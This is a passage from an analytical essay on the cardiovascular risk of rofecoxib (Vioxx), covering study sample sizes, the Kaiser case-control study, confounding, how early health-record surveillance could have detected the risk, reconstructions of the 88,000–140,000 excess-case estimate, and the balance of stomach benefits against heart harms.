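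Patadia and colleagues may have missed some early reports because they searched for "acute myocardial infarction" and two related terms, which might not catch cases filed simply as "myocardial infarction". Canada's official newsletter on adverse reactions had enough reports to print a table for the COX-2 inhibitors and to advise caution in patients at risk of heart disease. It also warned that the table could not show how often the reactions occurred, because it did not account for how many patients had used each drug or for how long.

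### How large a comparison has to be

Researchers who do know the number of users can compare rates directly, and a standard formula gives the amount of follow-up they need:

person-years in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₀ is the rate without the drug and r₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the excess risk almost quadruples the required follow-up.

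If the background rate is 8 per 1,000 person-years and the risk doubles, r₀ is 0.008 and r₁ is 0.016. The formula then gives 7.84 × 0.024 ÷ 0.000064, or about 2,900 person-years in each group. For a 20 per cent rise, it gives about 54,000.

| Relative risk | Person-years needed in each group | Heart attacks expected without the drug | Heart attacks expected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2,900 | 24 | 47 |
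| 1.5 | 9,800 | 78 | 118 |
| 1.3 | 25,000 | 200 | 260 |
| 1.2 | 54,000 | 430 | 520 |

APPROVe, with roughly 3,000 person-years in each group, was just about large enough to detect a doubling of cardiovascular risk. A three-year trial that could detect a 20 per cent rise would need about 36,000 patients, 14 times as many as APPROVe enrolled.

Detecting an increase in rare events takes even more follow-up. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a meningitis vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease with a background rate of about 1.5 cases per 100,000 person-years. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes 1.6 million person-years in each group. The government's vaccine safety database covered only about 100,000 of the 5.7 million doses distributed, so the first hint came from 15 spontaneous reports. Those reports were hard to interpret because the background rate alone would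 have produced about ten if every dose had been given to a patient and doctors had reported every case in the following six weeks.

### Studies of health records before the withdrawal

Several research groups used insurance and hospital records to check the VIGOR result while rofecoxib was still on sale. In 2002 Wayne Ray and colleagues published a study of patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. New users taking more than 25 mg a day had 1.93 times non-users' risk of serious coronary heart disease (confidence interval 1.09 to 3.42). Ray and colleagues found no increase at 25 mg or less.

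In a 2004 study of 54,475 older Americans in two state drug-benefit programmes, Daniel Solomon and colleagues found that patients on rofecoxib had 1.24 times the odds of a heart attack of patients on celecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.46). Compared with people on no NSAID, the ratio was 1.14, at the edge of statistical significance. The odds were again higher at doses above 25 mg a day. In 2003, Muhammad Mamdani and colleagues had found no difference between rofecoxib and other NSAIDs, but they did not analyse high doses separately.

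According to *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004), Merck responded to each study by saying that it was flawed and that only randomised trials could determine whether there was a risk. Topol objected that Merck was not starting such a trial. Drazen agreed with Merck that only a randomised trial could establish the true risk. But he faulted the manufacturers for responding to VIGOR and CLASS with trials of new uses for their drugs, in which they monitored patients' hearts more closely, instead of testing heart safety directly.

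### The Kaiser study

David Graham, of the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, led a larger study with colleagues from Kaiser Permanente, which provides health care to more than 6 million people in California. They began with 1,394,764 members aged 18 to 84 who had filled a prescription for any NSAID between 1999 and 2001. Over 2.3 million person-years, 8,143 of them were hospitalized for a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease.

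The researchers used a nested case-control design. They matched each person who had a heart attack (a case) with up to four controls of the same age, sex and region from the same group of NSAID users. The controls had not yet had a heart attack when the case had theirs. If a drug causes heart attacks, a larger share of cases than of controls should be taking it at that time. Among the cases, 68 were current users of rofecoxib and 4,658 were "remote" users, whose last NSAID prescription had run out more than 60 days earlier. Among the controls, 196 were current users and 18,720 were remote users. The crude odds ratio is therefore (68 ÷ 4,658) ÷ (196 ÷ 18,720), or 1.39.

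Graham and colleagues then adjusted for differences in earlier illness and medication:

| Current drug | Cases | Controls | Odds ratio compared with remote use (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio compared with celecoxib (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib, all doses | 68 | 196 | 1.34 (0.98–1.82) | 1.59 (1.10–2.32) |
| Rofecoxib, 25 mg a day or less | 58 | 188 | 1.23 (0.89–1.71) | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) |
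| Rofecoxib, more than 25 mg a day | 10 | 8 | 3.00 (1.09–8.31) | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) |
| Celecoxib | 126 | 491 | 0.84 (0.67–1.04) | 1 |
| Ibuprofen | 670 | 2,573 | 1.06 (0.96–1.17) | 1.26 (1.00–1.60) |
| Naproxen | 367 | 1,409 | 1.14 (1.00–1.30) | 1.36 (1.06–1.75) |

The researchers concluded that rofecoxib raised the risk compared with celecoxib and that naproxen did not protect the heart. The naproxen result was valuable because it was based on 367 cases and contradicted Merck's explanation of VIGOR. But like the earlier observational studies, it may understate the effect of taking naproxen regularly.

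The rofecoxib result was much less certain. Fewer than 2 per cent of the people in the study had received rofecoxib, and only 68 of the 8,143 cases were taking it at the time. The researchers therefore had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increased risk only if the odds ratio was about 1.5 or more. To detect a 20 per cent rise reliably, they would have needed at least 240 cases on rofecoxib, even with an unlimited number of controls. The high-dose estimate was based on ten cases and eight controls, and adjustment lowered it substantially from 5.03.

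Even the dose was uncertain for some patients, because some with 25 mg tablets were taking two a day and some with 50 mg tablets were taking half a tablet. A panel reviewed the prescription histories without knowing who had had a heart attack, and moved a patient to another dose group only if all its members agreed.

Graham and colleagues also inferred that the harm began early, because cases on the standard dose of rofecoxib had been taking it for an average of only 113 days. But if most people in the study took the drug for a few months at a time, most heart attacks would come within a few months whether or not the drug caused them.

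Merck withdrew rofecoxib while Graham was still preparing the paper. The study later became closely associated with his estimate of 88,000 to 139,000 extra American cases, but he told senators in *Testimony of David J. Graham* (2004) that he had based this range on the risks in Merck's trials, not on the Kaiser data.

### Why ratios between 0.8 and 1.5 were hard to trust

A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, but in ordinary practice doctors choose who gets it. If their reasons are related to a patient's risk of a heart attack, the drug will appear more dangerous or safer than it is, a problem epidemiologists call confounding.

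Suppose that a drug is harmless, that earlier heart disease triples the risk of a heart attack, and that researchers cannot see this history in their records. If 30 per cent of users and 15 per cent of non-users have heart disease, the users' average risk is 0.7 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times that of a person without it, and the non-users' is 0.85 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.3 times. The drug's relative risk will appear to be 1.6 ÷ 1.3, or 1.23, when it is actually 1. If the percentages are reversed, it will appear to be 0.81. Collecting more data of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but no closer to 1.

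The Kaiser data contain a likely example. Controls on celecoxib were older than controls on ibuprofen or naproxen and had clearly more heart disease than those on rofecoxib. After adjustment for these differences, celecoxib appeared to reduce the risk by 16 per cent. Yet in a trial against placebo, patients on celecoxib had 2.5 to 3.4 times as many cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, depending on the dose. Two other large trials found no clear increase. Either celecoxib is mildly protective at everyday doses or the adjustment did not account for which patients were getting it. The second possibility also affects the rofecoxib result, because the odds ratio of 1.59 is rofecoxib's 1.34 divided by celecoxib's 0.84. Graham had planned the comparison with celecoxib in advance, and it makes sense to compare two drugs that doctors prescribe for similar patients. But the clear result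 for rofecoxib at all doses together came from that comparison, and it partly reflects the low risk recorded for celecoxib.

Kaiser's records also lacked data on smoking, family history and aspirin use. The researchers telephoned a sample of controls to ask about these, and 817 answered. The answers did not differ significantly between users of different drugs, which makes a large bias less likely. But only 81 of the 817 were on rofecoxib, so the researchers could have missed moderate differences.

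Jenkins and Seligman reported that most observational estimates of the risk ratio for COX-2 inhibitors fell between 0.8 and 1.5. The FDA's advisers generally agreed that these studies could not settle whether the drugs carried a modestly higher risk than older NSAIDs, with the possible exception of rofecoxib at 50 mg. Two studies had found significant ratios of about 2 and 3 at that dose, and ratios that large are much harder to attribute to a hidden difference between patients. Merck's standard reply was therefore reasonable for the usual dose but rather weak for 50 mg.

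### Whether 100 million records would have shown the risk in months

After the withdrawal, several experts argued that the FDA could have found the problem far sooner if it had linked the country's health records. The best known of them, former FDA commissioner Mark McClellan, wrote in *Innovative Uses of Electronic Databases for Enhanced Post-Market Safety* that with well over 100 million people's records, the signal could have appeared in "a few months". Smith quotes him in *The plan to prevent the next Vioxx* as estimating "three or four months instead of five years". Richard Platt, a specialist in such data, made much the same claim alongside McClellan at the Institute of Medicine workshop.

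Health records of 100 million people would soon have included enough rofecoxib use to distinguish even a small rise in heart attacks from chance. Americans filled 4.84 million rofecoxib prescriptions in 1999, its first seven months on sale. If each lasted a month, that is about 400,000 person-years of use, of which the records would have covered about 140,000. Detecting a doubling of heart attacks takes 2,900 person-years in each group, and detecting a 20 per cent rise takes 54,000.

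Results from real data are also roughly consistent with the claim. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) retrospectively applied a sequential test to records from nine American health plans. This kind of test lets an analyst check the data repeatedly as they accumulate without raising the overall rate of false alarms. Of five drug and harm combinations already known to be real, four produced a signal, after 13 to 39 months. Platt and McClellan's workshop chart drew on a network of health plans with about 7 million members. A system with 100 million would gather data about 14 times as fast, which would shorten those waits to between one and three months.

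This scaling is optimistic, because few people take a drug in its first weeks on the market and insurers' records take six months to a year to reach researchers, according to Patadia and colleagues. More importantly, a system that can detect a true 20 per cent rise in risk within months can flag a false one just as quickly. With 140,000 person-years in each group, it would flag the harmless drug in the example above, which had an apparent relative risk of 1.23.

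### What the reconstructions found

Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, took a much simpler approach, counting monthly heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals without knowing which patients had taken rofecoxib. They added up the deviations from the 1997–1998 average, as factories do to detect a drifting machine, and set an alarm to go off falsely about once in 50 months. It first went off in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. A lasting rise began in November 2000 and ended in October 2004, a month after the withdrawal. Admissions were 18.5 per cent higher while rofecoxib was on sale than before and after.

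The timing is striking, but the rise is too big for rofecoxib and celecoxib alone to explain, unless their use in Boston was far above the national average. Americans filled about 25 million rofecoxib prescriptions in 2001, enough for about 2.1 million people to be taking it on an average day. Even if all of them were over 65, they would have been only about 6 per cent of that age group, so doubling their risk would have raised the total number of heart attacks by roughly 6 per cent at most. Adding celecoxib, and assuming it also doubled the risk, brings that maximum to about 12 per cent. The first alarm is especially doubtful, because few people were taking rofecoxib yet and a false alarm rate of one in 50 months gives about a one-in-five chance of a false alarm within a year.

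Patadia and colleagues used health records that showed who took the drug. The records came from the EU-ADR network, which joined databases covering 30 million people in several European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, they showed a relative risk of heart attack of 4.5 (confidence interval 2.84 to 6.72), above the signal threshold of 2. The ratio was probably high mainly because the network compared rofecoxib users with people who were younger and healthier. Rofecoxib users had 49 heart attacks in about 5,560 person-years that year, or 8.8 per 1,000 person-years. That is not much above the rate of 7.9 in the comparison groups of the CLASS trial, whose patients had arthritis but were not taking a COX-2 inhibitor. Patadia and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not correct for confounding and that the increase might reflect bias.

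Moslemzadeh and colleagues dealt with confounding more carefully in their British records. Their nested case-control analysis compared current users of rofecoxib with past users, so everyone in it had been prescribed the drug at some point. After two years of sales, the ratio for heart attack, stroke or heart failure was 1.48, but the confidence interval included 1 (0.95 to 2.32). After three years, the ratio was 1.46 and statistically significant (1.18 to 1.81). The extra year of data hardly changed the estimate and only narrowed the interval.

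A case-crossover design, which compares patients with themselves, produced a signal a year earlier. For each patient who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, the analysis compared rofecoxib use in the three months before the event with use in up to four earlier three-month periods. Anything constant about the patient, such as sex or family history, cancels out. After two years this gave a ratio of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25).

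That figure is almost certainly too high. When a new drug is becoming popular, patients are more likely to be taking it this month than a year ago, even if it has no effect on their hearts. Moslemzadeh and colleagues say that rising use inflates the estimate, and use was rising in the first two years. Some of the earlier periods may also have fallen before a patient's first prescription. The ratio had dropped to 1.83 by the end of the five years. A variant called the case-time-control design subtracts the trend in use by also following people who did not have the event. Moslemzadeh and colleagues report that Abbasi, Lund and colleagues tried it on Danish registers and still found a signal after a year and a half, while an ordinary comparison of users and non-users took three and a half years. So the advantage of these designs does not seem to come only from the drug's growing popularity.

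| Method | Data | First signal for rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly admissions (Brownstein and colleagues) | Two Boston hospitals | 8 months after launch |
| Users and non-users, no correction for confounding (Patadia and colleagues) | EU-ADR network | Third quarter of 2000 |
| Case-time-control (Abbasi and colleagues) | Danish registers | 1.5 years |
| Case-crossover (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | British medical records | 2 years |
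| Nested case-control (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | British medical records | 3 years |
| Cohort (Abbasi and colleagues) | Danish registers | 3.5 years |
| Spontaneous reports (Patadia and colleagues) | VigiBase | Last quarter of 2004 |

The fastest methods protect least against bias. The more careful ones took between one and a half and three and a half years, though in populations much smaller than 100 million. VIGOR finished ten months after the American launch, so most of these signals would have come after it. They could still have been useful, because VIGOR left open whether naproxen explained the result and whether the usual dose was also harmful. Health records could have provided evidence on both questions well before APPROVe did.

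### Hindsight and false alarms

All these researchers knew which drug to examine and which harm to look for. A regulator in 1999 would have had to watch hundreds of drugs for many kinds of harm. Screening 500 drugs for 50 kinds of event means 25,000 comparisons, and at the usual standard of significance more than 600 of them would show a false link to harm by chance alone. Confounding would add more. The researchers who replayed the records of the nine health plans included only two combinations with no known link. Neither set off an alarm, but a system that raised false alarms for half of all harmless drugs would still flag neither one time in four.

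The objection is weaker for rofecoxib than for most drugs, because researchers had suspected before its launch that it might promote clotting, and after March 2000 they also had the VIGOR results. Platt argued at the workshop that a surveillance system should start with harms there is already some reason to expect, and heart attacks on rofecoxib would have been among them. McClellan expected that some signals would still need a clinical trial to show whether the drug was the cause.

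In *Drug safety: The roles of big data and clinical experience*, Healy (2025) doubts that large databases have helped to resolve safety questions. He quotes a 2015 review that found that Sentinel, the records system the FDA built after the rofecoxib case, had not yet been the primary source for identifying any new drug risk that led to a major regulatory action. He also cites Madigan and colleagues, who put known side effects into similar databases and showed that analysis could miss them. Healy would rather rely on doctors who interview their patients, and he gives the example of sexual side effects of antidepressants, which patients could describe plainly but regulators were slow to accept.

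Healy's criticism of the databases' record is fair, but interviews would not have helped with rofecoxib. A patient who feels numb soon after the first tablet can say that it had never happened before, but neither a 70-year-old who has had a heart attack nor the doctor can tell whether it would have happened without the drug. Healy accepts that large studies have a role in heart problems that appear decades after exposure. The same reasoning applies to a heart attack after three months on a painkiller, because in both cases the harm shows up only when someone compares the rates in two groups.

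## How a relative risk became an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 cases

A comparison of two groups can show that a drug raises the rate of heart attacks. To estimate how many it caused in a whole country, one also needs to know how much of the drug people took and how often they would have had heart attacks without it. For rofecoxib, the calculation has to treat the usual and high doses separately, because their risks seemed to differ:

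excess cases = sum over doses of [person-years × background rate × (relative risk − 1)]

Graham and his Kaiser colleagues gave the best-known American estimate, 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease (heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths). They took their relative risks from Merck's trials, using 5 for doses above 25 mg a day, from VIGOR, and 2 for lower doses, from APPROVe. They used two background rates, 7.9 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years from the comparison groups in CLASS and 12.4 from the study of Tennessee Medicaid patients. Americans had filled 106.7 million rofecoxib prescriptions, 17.6 per cent of them for the high dose.

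The estimate was published without the calculation behind it or the assumed length of a prescription. The table is therefore a reconstruction, and it assumes that each prescription lasted 30 days.

| Step | 25 mg a day or less | More than 25 mg a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 87.9 million | 18.8 million | 106.7 million |
| Person-years, at 30 days each | 7.23 million | 1.54 million | 8.77 million |
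| Relative risk − 1 | 1 | 4 | |
| Excess cases at 7.9 per 1,000 person-years | 57,100 | 48,800 | 105,900 |
| Excess cases at 12.4 per 1,000 person-years | 89,600 | 76,600 | 166,200 |

The result, about 106,000 to 166,000, is a fifth higher than the published range. Using 25 days per prescription gives 88,000 to 138,000, almost exactly the published figures, so Graham and his colleagues probably assumed a length close to 25 days. The shorter period may allow for missed tablets or for patients who needed the drug only briefly.

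Nobody measured how many days of rofecoxib people took. PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004) quotes a Merck spokesman who objected that there was no reliable way to measure use, and therefore no reliable way to estimate the number of events. His point about measuring use is fair. If all two million people taking the drug at its withdrawal were American, the 13.9 million prescriptions that Brownstein and colleagues list for 2004 must have lasted about 40 days each, which would raise the published estimate by more than half. But two million may be the worldwide number. The number of events can still be estimated despite uncertainty of this size, which affects the total less than the choice of background rate and relative risk does.

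### Multiplying a risk or adding to it

The high dose accounts for 46 per cent of the published estimate but only 18 per cent of the prescriptions. Its relative risk of 5 has a confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.1. Varying the relative risk across that interval, with everything else unchanged, would move the lower published figure of 88,000 to anywhere between 55,000 and 242,000.

A larger problem is that the estimate applies this ratio to patients with much higher background rates of heart attack than those in VIGOR. Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist, told the Senate hearing that VIGOR patients had 7.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years on rofecoxib and 1.5 on naproxen, a difference of about 6. The published estimate applies the same fivefold ratio to background rates of 7.9 and 12.4. This gives 32 to 50 extra heart attacks per 1,000 person-years at the high dose, which is five to eight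 times the difference found in VIGOR.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree at the usual dose. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* reports that 24 patients on rofecoxib and 10 on placebo in APPROVe had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. That is a difference of 4.8 per 1,000 person-years, compared with the 7.9 to 12.4 assumed in the published estimate.

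It makes sense to multiply the relative risk by the heart attack rate in ordinary practice, because Merck's trials left out many people at high risk, and a drug that doubles everyone's risk causes more heart attacks among people whose risk was already high. Psaty cited a study in which 42 per cent of rofecoxib users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. In ordinary practice, naproxen users had 11.6 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, about eight times the rate in VIGOR. Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004) also warned in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* that APPROVe might understate the harm, because people with inflammatory arthritis are probably at higher risk than the trial's patients.

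But nobody has shown that the relative risk stays the same as the background rate rises. In APPROVe, it was 9.59 among patients with symptoms of diseased arteries and 1.58 among the rest, which suggests that it might even increase. However, the confidence interval for the first figure runs from 1.36 to 416, and the difference between the two could be due to chance (p = 0.096). In British records, by contrast, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a statistically significant increase in risk only among people with no history of cardiovascular disease.

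The European records described earlier allow a rough check. In 2000, rofecoxib users in those records had 8.8 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, including those that would have happened without the drug. At that rate, 7.3 million person-years of American use (assuming 25 days per prescription) would have included about 64,000 heart attacks in total. The published estimate is at least 88,000 cases caused by the drug alone. The European figure is based on only 49 heart attacks and leaves out sudden deaths outside hospital, and American users may have been less healthy. Even so, the average rate implied by the published inputs, 20 to 31 cases per 1,000 person-years among all users, looks too high.

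### Other inputs, other totals

Every row in the table uses the same American prescriptions and the same 25 days, and only the risk differs. Assuming 30 days instead would raise every total by a fifth. In rows that start from a ratio, the range comes from the two background rates.

| Source of the added risk | Extra cases per 1,000 person-years | Extra cases in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Published inputs: ratios of 2 and 5 | 12.1–18.9 | 88,000–138,000 |
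| Kaiser study, compared with celecoxib: 1.47 and 3.58 | 6.6–10.4 | 49,000–76,000 |
| Kaiser study, compared with people who had stopped taking NSAIDs: 1.23 and 3.00 | 4.3–6.7 | 31,000–49,000 |
| All placebo-controlled trials pooled: 1.43 | 3.4–5.3 | 25,000–39,000 |
| British records: 1.18 | 1.4–2.2 | 10,000–16,000 |
| APPROVe, all clotting events | 7.2 | 53,000 |
| APPROVe, 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, spread over three years | 5.3 | 39,000 |
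| APPROVe and VIGOR, observed differences in heart attacks (with sudden deaths in APPROVe) | 5.0 | 37,000 |

The rows differ in the events they cover. The pooled trials include strokes and deaths from any cause, and the British ratio covers strokes and heart failure. Applying those ratios to a background rate for heart attacks therefore counts only part of the harm.

Dividing 16 per 1,000 patients by three to get a yearly risk leads to an estimate of 39,000 American cases, or 47,000 at 30 days per prescription. That yearly risk is too low, because many patients stopped early and treatment with rofecoxib lasted 2.4 years on average. The rate of 7.2 per 1,000 person-years is better because it uses the time that patients were followed. Its confidence interval of 1.9 to 12.5 corresponds to 14,000 to 91,000 American cases. This range, from a single trial, covers almost every other estimate in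 the table.

Graham also gave the senators a much smaller figure, nearly 28,000, which he called "an extremely conservative estimate". It came from his FDA memo on the Kaiser study. According to PNHP, the exact figure was 27,785 cases beyond those expected on celecoxib, for 92.8 million prescriptions between 1999 and 2003. The encyclopedia entry *Drug Recalls* reprints parts of the memo, which gives ratios of 1.5 for the usual dose and 3.7 for the high dose.

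With those ratios and the same mix of doses, the formula gives 27,785 cases if the background rate was between 4 and 5 per 1,000 person-years. The total is smaller because both the background rate and the ratios are lower. The whole Kaiser group had 3.5 cases per 1,000 person-years, but most of its members were taking ibuprofen or naproxen, and the rofecoxib users in the study were older, so a rate of 4 or 5 may be too low for them. The comparison with celecoxib was not conservative either, because the study recorded a low risk for that drug.

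*Iatrogenic Effects of COX-2 Inhibitors in the US Population* (Vaithianathan, Hockey and colleagues, 2009) used a national survey of medical spending, rather than Merck's trials or Kaiser's records, to estimate how many heart attacks rofecoxib caused. The survey followed each respondent for two years. People who filled at least two rofecoxib prescriptions in the first year had 3.3 times the odds of a heart attack in the second. From this, the paper attributed 46,783 heart attacks between 1999 and 2004 to rofecoxib.

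That total is similar to the others, but the evidence behind it is weak. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.41 to 7.68. If the total is proportional to the excess risk, that interval is consistent with anything from about 8,000 to 136,000 heart attacks. The survey also linked rofecoxib to 4.28 times the odds of serious stomach or bowel bleeding, and older NSAIDs to 2.38 times. But in VIGOR, a randomised trial, rofecoxib caused fewer bleeds than naproxen, so doctors were probably giving rofecoxib to people already prone to bleeding, who may also have been in worse health in other ways.

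National statistics cannot settle whether the published estimate is right. It amounts to 16,000 to 26,000 cases a year, while almost a million Americans a year go to hospital with a heart attack, according to Brownstein and colleagues. An increase of about 2 per cent would be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary changes in smoking, treatment and diagnosis.

### The figure of 1.3 million worldwide

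The worldwide figure of 1.3 million extra events assumes that all 80 million users were like APPROVe patients, but American sales show that ordinary use was much shorter. If 20 million Americans filled 106.7 million prescriptions, the average user filled about five, enough for four and a half to five and a half months. Three years of treatment for all 20 million would have come to 60 million person-years, but the actual total was 7 to 9 million.

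If people in other countries took rofecoxib for about as long as Americans did, the 80 million users had 29 to 35 million person-years of treatment. At 5.3 to 7.2 extra events per 1,000 person-years, that gives about 160,000 to 250,000 worldwide. This too is a rough estimate, because nobody has published a worldwide count of days of treatment. Even the published American inputs, with 30-day prescriptions and the higher background rate, give only about 660,000 extra events when scaled up to 80 million people.

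Other writers multiplied the same risk by smaller populations. Langton and colleagues concluded that rofecoxib might have caused several thousand events in Australia, where 250,000 to 300,000 people were taking it at the withdrawal. At 16 events per 1,000 users, that is 4,000 to 4,800 events. They also gave the confidence interval for the rate, which was 3 to 28 per 1,000. Counting only current users avoids assuming that everyone who ever tried the drug took it for three years, but it still assumes that current users had taken it for as long as the people in the trial.

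Graham told the senators that the cardiologist Eric Topol had estimated up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes. That number is what 16 extra events per 1,000 patients comes to for ten million people, each treated for as long as the patients in APPROVe. In his article, *Failing the Public Health*, Topol wrote more cautiously that there "may be tens of thousands" of patients with major events attributable to the drug.

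### What patients would have taken instead

All these totals depend on what rofecoxib is compared with. Correcting the VIGOR ratio for a 14 per cent protective effect of naproxen lowers it from 5 to 4.3, which reduces the published range only modestly, to about 81,000–127,000 cases.

Comparing rofecoxib with no treatment gives an estimate of how many heart attacks the drug caused. That number may differ from how many would have been avoided if rofecoxib had never gone on sale, because most users had pain and many would have taken another NSAID. In the Kaiser data, naproxen users had 1.14 times the risk of people who had stopped taking NSAIDs. If every rofecoxib user had taken naproxen instead, the Kaiser estimate of 31,000 to 49,000 cases would fall to 23,000 to 36,000. If naproxen actually has no effect on the heart, the estimate would stay the same.

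The estimate also depends on how long people took the drug. Americans who used it took it for about five months on average, so most use must have fallen within the user's first 18 months. In APPROVe, the excess was only 2.0 events per 1,000 person-years during that period, compared with 13.3 afterwards. Applying the early figure to all American use gives 15,000 excess events, but the confidence interval runs from fewer events than on placebo to about 69,000 more. This lowers the plausible minimum but barely changes the maximum.

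The British records suggest that harm began well before 18 months. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a ratio of 1.05 in the first month of continuous use (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.20), 1.12 between one and three months, and 1.28 between three and six months. Only the last was statistically significant. About 30 per cent of the controls on rofecoxib had been taking it for a month or less. If the first month was harmless and Americans used the drug in much the same way, up to 30 per cent of the cases in an estimate that treats all months alike should not be counted.

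### From cases to deaths

Graham and his Kaiser colleagues noted that 44 per cent of Americans who have a heart attack or sudden cardiac death die of it, and inferred that many of the extra cases were fatal. They did not give a number of deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* nevertheless credits them with an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000, which is 44 per cent of 88,000 to 140,000, rounded. Graham told the senators that 30 to 40 per cent had probably died, or 26,000 to 56,000 people.

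Even if the number of cases is right, the 44 per cent fatality rate may be too high. In the Kaiser study, 27 per cent of cases were fatal, which would mean 24,000 to 38,000 deaths. The rate depends heavily on sudden deaths outside hospital. Only 11 per cent of the Kaiser patients who reached hospital with a heart attack died, but the study also counted 1,508 sudden deaths. Psaty put the fatality rate of heart attacks at about 25 per cent. If there were 37,000 extra cases instead of 88,000 or more, that rate would mean about 9,000 deaths.

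Any such calculation assumes that the extra heart attacks were as deadly as ordinary ones. APPROVe provides little support for this assumption but was too small to refute it. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* records ten deaths in each group, of which heart disease or stroke caused six on rofecoxib and five on placebo. Projecting that difference directly gives about 3,000 American deaths, but the data are compatible with anything from none to about 18,000. The excess of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials suggests greater harm, but those patients were much older and frailer than most users. Vaithianathan and colleagues estimated 26,603 deaths from rofecoxib and celecoxib together, including deaths from bleeding and stroke. The number of deaths is the least certain of the well-known figures because it is an uncertain number of cases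 multiplied by a fatality rate that nobody measured in rofecoxib users.

### What holds under every set of inputs

The figure of 1.3 million is too high with any of these inputs. It is also very hard to get the American total down to zero, because even a ratio of 1.16, the lower end of the confidence interval from the pooled placebo-controlled trials, gives about 9,000 extra cases with the lower background rate. Most of the other inputs give tens of thousands. The published range of 88,000 to 140,000 is possible, but it requires both a high relative risk and a high background rate. A total between 25,000 and 60,000 fits more of the evidence.

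The risk to a typical user was small under every estimate. Among 20 million American users, the published range means one extra case per 140 to 230 people, and 10,000 cases would mean one per 2,000.

It is much less clear how much of the harm came from the high dose. The high dose accounts for about a fifth of the cases based on the differences observed in VIGOR and APPROVe, but about two thirds based on the Kaiser ratios for people who had stopped taking NSAIDs. Graham told the senators that the FDA should have banned the high-dose tablet after VIGOR. Such a ban could have prevented most of the later cases if the Kaiser ratios are right, but only a minority if the trial differences are.

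## What patients gained from the drug and lost at its withdrawal

The estimate of 25,000 to 60,000 extra American cases covers only harm. Rofecoxib also spared some people ulcers and bleeding. Bombardier and colleagues cite an estimate that stomach and bowel complications from NSAIDs put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital each year and kill 16,500. Whether rofecoxib did more good than harm depends on how many of these complications it prevented, who took it, and what they would have taken otherwise.

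### Stomach events avoided and heart attacks added

VIGOR measured both effects in the same patients. Each group contributed about 2,700 person-years, so the counts convert easily into events per 1,000 patients treated for a year:

| Event | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Difference on rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed stomach events | 21 | 45 | 24 fewer |
| Complicated stomach events | 6 | 14 | 8 fewer |
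| Heart attacks | 7.4 | 1.5 | 6 more |
| All clotting events | 16 | 6.8 | 9 more |

Rofecoxib prevented four stomach events for each heart attack it added if all ulcers are counted, or about 1.3 if only complicated events are counted. The second comparison is fairer because many of the uncomplicated ulcers would have healed with treatment.

Deaths allow a more equal comparison, but they have to be estimated. If one in six complicated stomach events is fatal, as the national figures suggest, avoiding eight of them prevents 1.3 deaths. Garthwaite's *The Economic Benefits of Pharmaceutical Innovations* cites a lower risk of one death for every 1,200 patients who take an older NSAID for at least two months. If rofecoxib prevented 57 per cent of those deaths, matching the reduction in complicated events in VIGOR, it would save about 0.5 lives per 1,000 patients. Six extra heart attacks would cause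 1.5 deaths at a fatality rate of 25 per cent and 2.6 at 44 per cent. On these estimates, rofecoxib at the VIGOR dose is between slightly and clearly worse than naproxen. The trial was too small to check this; 0.5 per cent of patients died on rofecoxib and 0.4 per cent on naproxen.

The balance also differs from patient to patient. The next table shows it for five kinds of patient, assuming that rofecoxib prevents 57 per cent of complicated stomach events and multiplies the heart attack rate by the same relative risk in every patient, whatever their starting risk. Results are given for a relative risk of 2, as in APPROVe, and of 5, as in VIGOR. The second row uses the rates from VIGOR, and the others are illustrative. All figures are per 1,000 patients treated for a year.

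| Patients | Stomach events on naproxen | Heart attacks on naproxen | Stomach events avoided | Heart attacks added if relative risk is 2 | Heart attacks added if relative risk is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stomach risk, low heart risk | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Average VIGOR patient | 14 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 6 |
| High stomach risk, low heart risk | 30 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| Low stomach risk, high heart risk | 5 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
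| High stomach risk, high heart risk | 30 | 12 | 17 | 12 | 48 |

Rofecoxib looks like a good choice for someone with a history of ulcers and a healthy heart, and a bad one for someone with heart disease and no stomach problems. The harm shown in the last column is probably too high for people at high heart risk, since nobody has shown that a fivefold ratio applies to them.

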